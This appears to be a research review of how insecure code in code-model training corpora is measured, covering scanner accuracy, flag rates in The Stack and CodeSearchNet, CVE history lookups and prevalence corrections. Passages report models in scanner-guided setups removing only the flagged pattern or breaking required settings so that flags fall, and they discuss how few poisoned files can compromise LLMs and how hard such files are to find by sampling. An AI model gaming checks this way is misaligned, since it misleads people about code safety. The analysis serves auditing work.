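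The second agent confirmed flaws in 83 of the clean files (12.7%), or 95 (14.5%) counting partial successes. These figures don't give the scanners' recall, because nobody tested the 701 flagged files to see how many were truly insecure. They could also understate how many clean files were insecure, since the second agent tested only flaws that the first had proposed, and the container had no network access, which rules out some attacks.

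Some of the confirmed flaws may not be real or may not matter much. Both agents used the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, so the second could repeat the first one's mistakes, and no human checked the results. The second agent confirmed all 29 proposed flaws in two closely related categories of weak random numbers (CWE-330 and CWE-338). Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming one of these often only requires showing that a random number generator isn't designed for cryptography, which both agents can tell by reading the code. Whether using such a generator matters depends on what the program uses the numbers for.

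The 12.7% is also weak evidence about model-written code. RedCode, a collection of dangerous programs for testing AI agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. Only 12 came from CyberNative, a dataset of deliberately vulnerable code that the researchers describe as written by language models.

Still, the study gives a useful list of what the two scanners missed. The second agent confirmed nine cases of password hashing that is too easy to crack (CWE-916) and six of missing authorization (CWE-862), two types that neither scanner reported anywhere in the 1,355 files. It also confirmed 27 cases of uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), where an attacker can make a program use excessive memory or computing time. Bandit missed these even though it has a rule for that type and had flagged other examples.

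This kind of testing takes a lot of compute and time. The two agents used about 96 million tokens and 29 hours, or roughly 150,000 tokens and two and a half minutes for each clean file. At that speed, running one test at a time, a sample of 10,000 clean files would take about 18 days. An auditor could manage that, but testing the 528 million training files in popular languages would take over 2,600 years.

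### A better result for CodeQL

CodeQL did much better in a small check by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. They changed selected parameters of language models so that the models would write safer code, and used CodeQL to measure the result. To check its accuracy, they inspected 40 programs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and agreed with it on 37. Its precision was 95.0% and its recall 90.5%.

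Several features of this test favour CodeQL. The prompts include the declarations a program needs to compile, and the researchers discarded any output that still failed to compile. They also used 41 selected rules, 12 of them specific to the scenarios in the test. When researchers first built the benchmark, they checked the rules by hand and found two mistakes, which the CodeQL team then fixed. An auditor could prepare rules this carefully for a few types of flaw, but a corpus has no list of the flaws each file is likely to contain.

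The recall figure also depends on the sample being half flagged and half unflagged programs. CodeQL was wrong about 2 of the 20 programs it had called secure and right about 19 of the 20 it had flagged. At those rates, if it flagged 30% of 1,000 programs, about the share it flagged for one of the edited models, it would catch 285 insecure programs and miss 70, for a recall of 80%. If it flagged 12%, recall would fall to 56%, because the same error rate would apply to more unflagged programs.

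Twenty unflagged programs are also too few to measure that error rate well. Finding 2 insecure programs among them is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 30%. At that rate, recall would be below 60% even if CodeQL flagged 30% of all programs.

The three errors are of familiar kinds. Sun and colleagues give an example in which CodeQL flagged a C program for writing a formatted number into a 100-character buffer, although the number was always short enough to fit. In an example of a missed flaw, a program allocates memory and uses it without checking whether the allocation succeeded.

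### Guiding and grading with the same scanner

Many researchers use scanners to grade methods for making models write safer code. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used scanners to evaluate the code, and four of those included no manual inspection. Scanner grades are especially misleading if the same scanner also guided the model.

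Lunghi and colleagues tested ways to use scanner warnings to fix code written by models. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program after each line the model writes. If Semgrep flags a line, the system deletes that line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Their Comment method puts the warning into the code as a comment. They also tested two versions of an older method, FDSP, in which the model finishes the program and then repairs it in response to flags from Bandit or Semgrep.

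These four methods and three models give 12 comparisons with unguided code on RiskyPy. The researchers first counted the programs that worked and that neither scanner flagged. All 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, of 12 to 48 percentage points. They then counted the programs that worked and that the benchmark's judge rated secure. Only 2 of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement, both with DeepSeek.

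Even the real gains were much smaller than the gains measured by flags. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no flags rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and were secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. With Comment, the working and unflagged share rose by 12 points while the working and secure share fell by 7, although that fall wasn't statistically significant. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without a scanner, raised the working and secure share by 11 points, nearly as much as Steering.

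Counting flags exaggerates the benefit partly because many flags were false alarms. On RiskyPy, the judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure. If the model rewrites such a program and the flag disappears, that counts as an improvement even though the program is no safer.

The model can also remove the pattern a rule matches but leave the program insecure. Lunghi and colleagues found this in about 9% to 12% of the cases where a rule interrupted the model on RiskyPy. They note that the program may still be insecure because of a second, unrelated flaw, so the model has not necessarily hidden the original one. When it has, the flaw is harder to find.

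Counting flags without checking whether programs work makes the problem worse. The version of FDSP that uses Semgrep cut the flag rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52% of the model's programs ended up unflagged and broken, and slightly fewer than before were both working and secure. On BaxBench, the models removed the network setting that the task required in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. This made the applications unreachable, so both flags and successful attacks went down.

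Grading with a different scanner may not solve this. Bandit's flag rate also fell when Semgrep guided the model, but the two tools share rules for the most common patterns in these programs, including `eval` and unsafe XML parsing. The problem is milder for Sun and colleagues because they graded with CodeQL but edited their models using 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions instead of CodeQL's flags. The same concern applies to anyone who filters a training corpus with a scanner and then judges the trained model with the same scanner.

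### Why headline rates differ

Published figures for how often models write insecure code range from a few percent to almost 90%. The security company Veracode found flaws in 45% of its coding tasks, a widely reported figure. Schreiber and Tippe (2025) found a much lower rate in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments crediting an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, and CodeQL reported a flaw with a CWE in 861 of the 7,117 files, or 12.1%.

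| Code | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| GitHub files, Schreiber and Tippe | CodeQL flag with a CWE | 12% |
| GPT-4o samples, Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL flag | 20% |
| The same samples | Semgrep flag | 40% |
| The same samples | Human reviewers | 39% |
| Working programs by 11 open models, Rahman and colleagues | Failed a security test | 24–60% |
| Working programs by two frontier models, Rahman and colleagues | Failed a security test | 6–8% |
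| Working programs on SecEvalPlus, Lunghi and colleagues | Failed a security test | 62–87% |

Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, while the model explained only 6%. Security benchmarks consist of tasks where it is easy to make a dangerous mistake, but people who credit ChatGPT in a GitHub comment may have asked it for anything, including code that handles no untrusted data. The rate of insecure code on a benchmark is therefore not an estimate of the share of all model-written code that is insecure.

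Newer models may also do better. The two frontier models in the table, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had far lower rates than the open ones. But the researchers tested them on only 80 of the 899 tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the open models' rates. On the same 80 tasks, two AI agents built on small open models left about a third of their working solutions insecure.

The choice of scanner can double the rate, as it did for GPT-4o. The rate can also have little to do with how much of the code is insecure. CodeQL flagged about 11% of the secure samples in that test. If it made false reports about as often on the GitHub files, it would have flagged nearly 12% of them even if hardly any were insecure. This isn't an estimate, because the GitHub files differed from the test samples and Schreiber and Tippe may have used different rules. But nobody checked their flags against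 any ground truth.

The rate also depends on which findings are counted. In the GitHub study, CodeQL flagged 46% of the files it scanned, but 25% had only recommendations, most often about unused code, and 21% had a warning or an error. The 12% covers findings with a CWE, and even these include failures to release a resource such as an open file, which are often harmless. The mix of languages affects the rate too. Among the files that credited ChatGPT, it was 16% for Python and 2.5% for TypeScript.

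A person rather than a model may have written some of the flagged GitHub code. The researchers treated everything after the comment as AI-generated, but the first security-relevant finding was typically 43 lines below it.

Researchers also differ in which programs they count. In the BaxBench tests, attacks succeeded on 32% of all the applications that DeepSeek wrote without guidance, but on 41% of those that worked. Sun and colleagues remove duplicate outputs before calculating their rate, so an insecure program that a model writes 20 times counts only once. This could make a large difference, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, for 86% of the insecure programs, every other working program for the same task, model and setting was insecure too.

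### How far to trust the ground truth

A scanner's low scores may partly reflect problems with the ground truth. To check the language model that judged RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed on only 33. The first judged 40% of the programs insecure, and the second 66%.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Two people who labeled 60% and 34% of programs secure at random would agree on about 47% of them. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible. The experts agreed 19 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 53, for a kappa of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The language model agreed with each expert on 72% to 74% of programs, more often than the experts agreed with each other.

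In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the first expert considered the program secure and the second didn't. This suggests they saw similar things in the code but had different standards for what counts as insecure. The scanners' precision on RiskyPy would therefore be higher if the stricter expert had set the ground truth, and lower if the more lenient one had.

The reviewers in the GPT-4o study had a kappa of 0.94 on the samples they both judged. Their question was easier, since they only had to say whether one named flaw was present. An auditor who needs consistent labels could also ask about one type of flaw at a time, but would then learn nothing about the others.

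Security tests are more consistent than people, but they can be unfair. Rahman and colleagues say that in some of their tasks, the security tests check requirements that the prompt never mentions, such as a limit. Anyone who judges a program by reading it will do badly on those tasks. On a sample of 148 tasks, the scanners flagged 18% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. At the same false-positive rate, GPT-5.6 Sol identified only 21% of the insecure programs. The scanners' low recall may therefore be partly due to flaws that nobody could have recognised from the code alone.

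Reviewers of a training corpus will probably disagree more than these experts did. Everyone in these studies knew what each program was supposed to do, but a file in a corpus often comes with no description of its purpose or of who can send it data.

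## What has been measured in training corpora

An auditor can measure a corpus by scanning the text of each file, or by checking the files' later history in public repositories and counting those that somebody repaired. The second method draws on the judgment of programmers who maintained the files and knew what they were for, which is hard for a reviewer to tell from a file without its project. Researchers have tried both methods, though apparently never on the same files.

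Scanners raised security flags on about 1% of the functions in one collection of Python code and 6% in another. In a cleaned version of The Stack v2, about 0.02% of files are linked to a CVE by their history. These figures count different things, and none measures the prevalence of insecure code.

### Flag rates in Python functions

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, scanned part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of over two million functions from GitHub, each with its programmer's description. About 455,000 of the functions are in Python, and the researchers used one of the four data files, which has 113,811 functions. They removed the comments, saved each function as a separate file and ran Bandit on it.

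Bandit flagged 6,965 functions, or 6.1%, while Xia and Alalfi had expected 10% to 15%. The flagged problems included outdated cryptography, hardcoded passwords, SQL commands assembled from strings and web requests without timeouts. Xia and Alalfi acknowledge that some flags are false and say the dataset was too large to check by hand. However, checking a random sample of a few hundred flags would have been enough to estimate precision.

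Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran Semgrep on a much larger set from the first version of The Stack. They downloaded about 24 million Python files and extracted every function that had a description, about 73 million. They then dropped tests, placeholders, long functions and functions with unsuitable descriptions, such as very short ones. This left 5.5 million functions, of which 4,413,130 formed the training set. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions in the training set (4.98%) and reported syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84%).

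The 4.98% figure covers every kind of quality problem. Of the 686 Semgrep rules, 582 were about security, but only about 20% of the flagged functions (roughly 44,000, or 1.0% of the set) had a security flag. More than half of the issues were breaches of good practice, most often opening a text file without specifying its character encoding. Of the functions with security flags, 24% involved the deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have written. SQL injection and weak cryptography were also common.

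An older study found much higher rates because it counted style issues. Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, ran Bandit and Pylint, a general checker for Python, on 508,707 samples from three training sets. According to Improta and colleagues, the study found at least one quality issue in 39% to 97% of the functions, depending on the set. The issues Pylint reported most often were bad indentation and long lines. Improta and colleagues had removed such issues from their own data by reformatting every function before their scan.

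| Code | Scanner | What counts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Three training sets, Siddiq and colleagues | Pylint | Any quality issue | 39–97% |
| CodeSearchNet, Xia and Alalfi | Bandit | Any flag | 6.1% |
| The Stack, Improta and colleagues | Semgrep | Any quality issue | 5.0% |
| The same functions | Semgrep | Security flag | 1.0% |

Part of the gap between 6.1% and 1.0% is also due to differences in labelling. A web request without a time limit counts towards the first figure because Bandit reports it as a security problem, but not towards the second because Semgrep's rules class it as a breach of good practice. Such requests were among the most frequent breaches of good practice.

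How often Bandit flags code also depends on the kind of program. Siddiq and colleagues manually checked 380 of its flags, including 186 from Code Clippy, a set of GitHub files, and 25 from APPS, a set of solutions to competition and interview problems. If they drew flags in proportion to how many each set produced, as seems likely, Code Clippy had about six times as many flags per code sample as APPS. Competition programs rarely handle passwords, databases or web requests, so security rules have less to match.

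### What the hand check confirmed

Two members of Improta's team judged 400 randomly chosen issues, with a third settling disagreements, and considered 97.75% correct, leaving nine errors. If about 80 of the 400 were security issues, in line with their share of flagged functions, 89% of the security flags would have been correct even if all nine errors were among them. Semgrep's precision was only 52% on the GPT-4o samples and 66% on real Python CVEs.

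The reviewers probably judged whether each flag matched its rule, which is easier than judging whether the code was exploitable. A rule against MD5, an outdated way of computing a short fingerprint of data, correctly flags any code that uses MD5, but that use is a security flaw only if something depends on the fingerprint being hard to forge. In one of the paper's examples, a model-written function applies MD5 to a vehicle's listing number to fill a column. Semgrep flagged it for weak cryptography (CWE-327), although nothing in the function suggests that anyone would gain from a forgery. A reviewer could reasonably call that flag correct. It is therefore safer to read the 1.0% as the share of functions that match Semgrep's security rules than as the share that an attacker could exploit.

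### Code that the scans left out

Both scans covered only functions with a description, so they left out code outside functions, where Python programs often keep settings and sometimes passwords. The 4.4 million functions in the larger scan are about 6% of the documented functions the researchers extracted, and short, documented functions may be better written than the rest.

Splitting files into functions also removes more context, because the scanner gets each function without its callers, even when they are in the same file. Neither scan measured the tool's recall, which an auditor would need in order to estimate prevalence.

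Some code is insecure because of the library versions it specifies, rather than its own logic. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that language models specify when they write programs. In 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, the chosen versions included one with a known vulnerability. A model could learn such a choice from files that name an old version but contain nothing that Bandit would flag.

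Instruction datasets, which pair requests with solutions, are largely unmeasured. No published scan appears to give a security flag rate for a large synthetic dataset, in which a model wrote the solutions. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes a way to generate such a dataset for teaching secure coding. It also reports a manual check of 291 snippets, but these were written by four models and had already been labeled secure by CodeQL, so the check gives no rate for the training examples. Rates from tests of model-written code don't provide a reliable estimate for these datasets either, because they depend heavily on the tasks.

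### Looking up what happened to each file

Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code instead of scanners. This research archive covers nearly all public repositories and their version histories. It holds over 26 billion distinct file versions, almost 45 times as many as the full dataset they examined.

Suppose a corpus contains the imaginary shop's file with `find_invoices`. The auditor looks up the file's hash in World of Code, which links it to every commit in any public project that replaced exactly this content with a new version. The auditor then searches the messages of those commits. Jahanshahi and Mockus count the old version as buggy if a message contains a word such as "fix", "bug", "issue" or "error", and as vulnerable if a message contains a CVE number.

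Searching across projects is important because The Stack v2 contains only the latest commit of each repository. An outdated file in it is presumably often a copy that one project left unchanged after another had repaired its own. About 15% of the files in the full dataset appear in more than one project, and for two thirds of those, the project named in the corpus was not the first to contain the file. An auditor who checked only the named project could easily miss a repair made elsewhere. Many repairs were also old, as the commits that updated files had a median date of June 2020, more than three years before BigCode's snapshot of the archive.

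The cleaned set in the table is the smaller, more heavily filtered version of the corpus, which covers 17 programming languages.

| | Full set | Cleaned set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of those, files changed in a fix commit | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Of those, files changed in a commit naming a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Complete count of files changed in CVE commits | — | 19,944 |
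| Complete count of CVEs named | — | 6,947 |

Each percentage after the first is a share of the line above it, so the 2.4% is not the share of the whole corpus with a known vulnerability. For the cleaned set, applying the three percentages in turn gives about 24,000 files, fairly close to the 19,944 that Jahanshahi and Mockus counted. The same calculation for the full set gives about 410,000 files, or 0.07%. This figure is rough because the last two percentages come from a sample of commits rather than files.

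Jahanshahi and Mockus sampled one commit in 128 and say that readers can multiply the counts by 128 as a simpler way to scale up. This works reasonably well for commits. The cleaned set's sample has 83 CVE commits, which implies 10,624, and the complete count was 11,907. But the method overestimates files, because a file version that many projects copied can be replaced many times, and each replacement gives it another chance of entering the sample. The 756 files those commits changed imply 96,768, nearly five times the complete count. For the full set, the same method implies 649 million files with newer versions, which is more files than the set contains.

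Jahanshahi and Mockus also credit deduplication with reducing the share of buggy files, but their comparison can't establish this. The deduplicated set should have been a subset of the full one, yet the two lists of files overlapped by only 26%, so the lower share may come from other differences between the files.

### Whether a later fix shows that a file was insecure

The method treats a commit as a fix if its message contains certain words. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 random commits and found that three were not clearly bug fixes. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 3% to 38%. They suggest manually reviewing the CVE matches as future work. A message can also name a CVE because the commit adds a test, for example, or updates a list of known vulnerabilities.

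A bigger problem is the assumption that every file changed in a CVE commit was vulnerable. In the full set's sample, 845 such commits changed 20,765 files, or about 25 per commit. Security fixes are usually much smaller. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports 534 commits linked to CVEs that changed 793 C, C++ and Java files, or about 1.5 per commit. The comparison is imperfect because The Stack v2 includes many more kinds of file. Still, if each commit in the sample had repaired 1.5 files, only about 6% of the 20,765 files would have been vulnerable.

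A few very large commits could account for much of the average. Some projects contain a full copy of another project's library, and their maintainers may replace the whole copy to fix one file. Every replaced file that is also in the corpus then counts as vulnerable. Even in an ordinary fix, the programmer may change a test or the documentation along with the faulty code.

The complete count for the cleaned set is 19,944 files from 11,907 commits, or 1.7 per commit. This understates how many files each commit changed, because it counts a file once no matter how many commits changed it and leaves out changed files that aren't in the cleaned set. In a sample of commits for the same set, the figure was about nine. The paper's summary says that the cleaned set includes files "vulnerable to 6,947 known CVEs", but Jahanshahi and Mockus counted the CVEs named in commits that later changed some of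 the set's files. The number of vulnerable files could be well below 19,944.

### Flaws with no recorded fix

The true number of insecure files could also be far higher, because the method only finds flaws that somebody noticed, repaired and described. Over 80% of the files in the full set have no known newer version, so the method can't identify flaws in them. About 58% are files that someone created and never changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that these files are probably little used and of low quality, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. Some may have needed no changes.

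Files that received more attention are much more likely to have a recorded fix. The published counts imply that 39% of files with an earlier version also had a later one, compared with 5% of first versions. Abandoned prototypes will therefore tend to appear free of flaws, however many they contain.

Exact matching also misses edited copies. Changing a single space in a copied file gives it a different hash, so a repair to the original can't be traced to the copy. Programmers repair some security flaws without naming a CVE, and many flaws never receive one.

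The two methods miss different flaws. If the imaginary shop were an abandoned student project, a scanner could still flag the SQL injection in `find_invoices`, but there would be no later fix to look up. A scanner would probably overlook the missing permission check in `delete_invoice`, but an auditor could find it through the history if a maintainer had later added the check. Neither method finds a missing check that nobody ever added.

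Researchers could combine the methods by confirming by hand which of the 19,944 files were vulnerable, then scanning all the files and their later versions. This would directly measure a scanner's recall on files from a training corpus, but only for flaws that somebody had already found.

### Why outsiders can't check closed corpora

A scanner needs the text of the files, and a history lookup needs at least their hashes. Companies often publish neither, even when they release a model's weights. Improta and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model whose developers say they trained it on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. Semgrep flagged 7.1% of the functions the model generated before any further training. The researchers had no access to the original training data, so they couldn't tell whether it had led the model to generate the flagged code.

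A model's output is weak evidence of what its training corpus contains. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, concludes that no one can reliably trace an output to its sources when the training data is undisclosed. The output also depends on the model's design, its later tuning, the prompt and the way it selects each token. Improta and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model often left the parentheses off function calls and wrote pointless conditions, even though both faults were rare in the functions they had trained it on.

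Patterns that many models share are somewhat more informative. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, models from different families tended to choose the same vulnerable library versions. Ten of the 1,289 vulnerable versions accounted for 26% of the 6,378 vulnerable choices. This suggests a common source, possibly the popularity of those versions in public code, but it doesn't show how many files in any particular corpus name them.

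A company could allow a history lookup without releasing any code by publishing the hashes of its training files. It would have to hash the original files, since removing a password or reformatting the code changes the hash. Publishing the hashes would reveal which public files the company had used, which it may want to keep secret. The company could instead do the lookup itself and publish only the totals, but outsiders could not verify them. Neither approach would work for private or synthetic code, which has no public history.

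## What a flag rate and a sample can say about a whole corpus

Bandit flagged 6.1% of the Python functions that Xia and Alalfi scanned. An auditor who estimates the prevalence of insecure code from such a figure faces two kinds of error. Measurement error arises because the scanner misses some insecure code and flags some secure code. Sampling error arises because the scanned files may differ by chance from the rest of the corpus. Scanning more files reduces only the sampling error, which is often already tiny.

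Sample size matters far more when the auditor wants to show that something is absent. A clean sample of 10,000 files is good evidence that bad files make up only a small share of a corpus, whatever its size, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a large corpus contains a few hundred of them.

### Correcting a flag rate for the scanner's errors

A scanner flags some of the insecure files and some of the secure ones, so

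flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving this for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the imaginary audit of 1,000 files, the scanner had a flag rate of 13%, a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The correction gives the true prevalence as 3% divided by 30%, or 10%.

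Nobody has measured Bandit's recall and false-positive rate on the functions that Xia and Alalfi scanned. The table shows what prevalence their 6.1% would imply under different assumptions.

| False-positive rate | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| 4% | 8.1% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| 6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 7.6% | −6.7% | −2.9% | −1.8% |

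A corpus could have the same flag rate whether one function in five is insecure or one in a thousand. Small changes in the false-positive rate matter most, because nearly all the functions may be secure, in which case even a low rate produces many false flags.

The negative values in the last row are impossible. The flag rate is a weighted average of the recall and the false-positive rate, so it must lie between them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a result below zero means the assumed rates could not have produced the observed flag rate at any prevalence. Chance can explain a small shortfall, but with 113,811 functions the sampling error is only about 0.14 percentage points. If an auditor had measured the 7.6% false-positive rate somewhere else, it probably doesn't apply to these functions.

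This happens easily. The figures that *PyFlow* gives for Bandit on real CVEs imply a recall of 28% and a false-positive rate of 20% (about 20 of the 98 patched versions wrongly flagged). With these rates, the correction gives a prevalence of about −190%. The rates may be right, but they describe whole projects with a history of vulnerabilities, whereas Xia and Alalfi scanned single functions. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable recall and false-positive figures perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction.

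Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and set the estimate to zero whenever the share of pairs judged similar fell below the model's false-positive rate of 3.2%. In a code audit, readers could mistake such a zero for evidence that the corpus has no insecure files, when the error rates assumed for the scanner may be wrong for that corpus.

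The correction also fails if the recall equals the false-positive rate, because it then divides by zero. For example, a scanner without a rule for missing authorization never flags a file for this flaw, so both rates are zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a similar case at their company, where an automatic check passed all 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The check responded only to crashes and failed assertions, so no formula could have estimated the quality of the agent's answers from its flag rate of zero.

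When flaws are very rare, even a good scanner can produce mostly false flags. About 0.02% of the files in the cleaned version of The Stack v2 are linked to a CVE by their history. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 44 files for each CVE-linked file. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, faced the same problem at a prevalence of about one in a thousand. It applied the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, where true cases were common. An auditor could do the same with files that handle passwords, for example, but would learn nothing about flaws in the files left out.

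An auditor who can review some flags doesn't need the false-positive rate. The flag rate times the precision is the share of all files that are insecure and flagged, and so is the prevalence times the recall. Therefore

prevalence = flag rate × precision / recall.

Reviewing a few hundred random flags would give the precision on the corpus itself. If half of Bandit's flags were right and its recall were 30%, prevalence would be about 10%. Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding insecure code that the scanner missed. But recall can't exceed 100%, so the flag rate times the precision gives the minimum prevalence. If half the flags were right, at least 3% of the functions would be insecure.

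### Sampling error against measurement error

Rogan and Gladen also gave a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected figure. Write *q* for the flag rate among *n* scanned files, *r* for the recall measured on *m* insecure files, *f* for the false-positive rate measured on *s* secure files, and *p* for the corrected prevalence. Then

variance of *p* = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *r*(1 − *r*)*p*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)²/*s*] / (*r* − *f*)².

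The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of *p*. Scanning more files shrinks only the term with *n*. The terms with *m* and *s* shrink only if experts judge more files. A small gap between recall and false-positive rate makes all three terms larger.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to apply the correction to a security scan. The scanner flagged 26.1% of 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that AI agents load to perform a task. Two security researchers independently labelled 200 skills from the same collection without seeing the scanner's results. The scanner had flagged 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and 8 of the 137 others, for a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected prevalence is 26.5%, close to the flag rate because the missed skills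 and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

If the 31,132 skills were a random sample from a larger collection, the sampling error on the flag rate would be about ±0.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues give an interval several times wider for the corrected figure, 23.1% to 30.2%. Even this seems too narrow, because their stated margin on recall, ±5.3 points, would be right for a test on 200 vulnerable skills. They had only 63, which gives about ±9 points. Recalculating with 63 vulnerable and 137 non-vulnerable skills gives an interval of about 21% to 31%. The number of skills scanned accounts for less than 2% of the variance, so scanning a million more would barely narrow the interval.

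At low prevalence, the false-positive rate is usually the main source of uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a 95% interval from about −5% to 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

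The formula's interval can be unreliable, particularly near zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the original interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. One alternative is to simulate the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing both the scanned files and the expert-labelled ones.

The study of The Stack v2 has a similar imbalance, although it used file histories instead of a scanner. Jahanshahi and Mockus found a newer version for 17.3% of a sample of 4,553,119 files, with a 95% margin of sampling error of roughly ±0.035 percentage points. But they could not link 2.5% of the sampled files to any commit. If every one of those files had a newer version, the true share would be 19.8%, a difference about 70 times that margin.

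The share of files with a known bug is even more uncertain. Commits that Jahanshahi and Mockus classed as fixes had changed 17.3% of the files with newer versions, and files with newer versions happen to make up the same percentage of the corpus. Multiplying the two gives 3.0% of the whole corpus. Because Jahanshahi and Mockus checked only 20 commits by hand, about 3% to 38% of the fix labels could be wrong. If the same error rate applies to files, between 1.9% and 2.9% of the corpus has a recorded bug fix. Checking 200 commits would have narrowed the uncertainty about wrong labels to around ±5 points, a much better use of time than adding more files. The 1.9% to 2.9% range also leaves out fixes whose commit messages contain none of the keywords.

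### Prevalence in a larger corpus

Suppose about 10% of the files in a corpus are insecure, and an auditor wants to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If experts judge every file correctly, they need to review about 3,457 random files. A formula in *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), a guide for animal health surveys, adjusts this number for population size. It gives 3,456 for a corpus of 10 million files and 3,457 for a corpus of 3 billion.

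The size of the corpus hardly matters because the chance that a random file is insecure depends only on the share of insecure files. So a sample of a given size works about equally well in any large corpus for ruling out a flaw that affects more than a certain share of files. In an example from *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European report on disease surveillance, the required sample rises only from 313 animals to 332 when the calculation assumes an infinite population.

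However, the harm from planted documents may depend on their number rather than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that as few as 250 were enough to compromise models of several sizes, even when the rest of the training data was much larger. That is one in 40,000 files in a corpus of 10 million, and one in 12 million in a corpus of 3 billion.

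### What a clean sample rules out

If a share *p* of files is bad, the chance that *n* random files are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest share still reasonably compatible with a clean sample can be taken as the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication, and suggested using it for more than 30 patients.

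If all 10,000 files in a sample are clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad files is 0.03%. In a corpus of 3 billion files, that allows for up to 900,000 bad ones.

The chance of meeting a planted document is a separate calculation. Suppose someone has planted *k* files, the auditor samples a fraction *f* of the corpus, and the review recognises a planted file with probability *r*. The auditor finds any particular planted file with probability *f* × *r* and misses it with probability 1 − *f* × *r*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

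1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ᵏ.

This treats the planted files as independent, although they aren't quite, because drawing one file leaves one fewer place in the sample for the others. The difference is negligible here. Leech's *Calculation of Hypergeometric Sample Sizes* describes the version with perfect recall as a very close approximation to the exact answer. Leech needed it for a similar problem, working out how much of a batch of foot-and-mouth vaccine to test for leftover live virus.

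The table shows both calculations for a clean sample of 10,000 files, assuming perfect review. The last column gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 planted files.

| Corpus | Bad files still possible (rule of three) | Chance of drawing one of 250 | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million files | 3,000 | 22% | 119,000 |
| 100 million files | 30,000 | 2.5% | 1.2 million |
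| 583 million files | 175,000 | 0.4% | 6.9 million |
| 3 billion files | 900,000 | 0.08% | 36 million |

The full dataset that Jahanshahi and Mockus examined has 583 million files. An auditor who recognised every planted file would need to review about 6.9 million files for the sample to contain three planted ones on average. At the speed of the AI agents that attacked code for Pourleyli and colleagues, this would take about 35 years if the tests ran one at a time. An auditor who recognised only 60% of planted files would need to review 11.6 million files.

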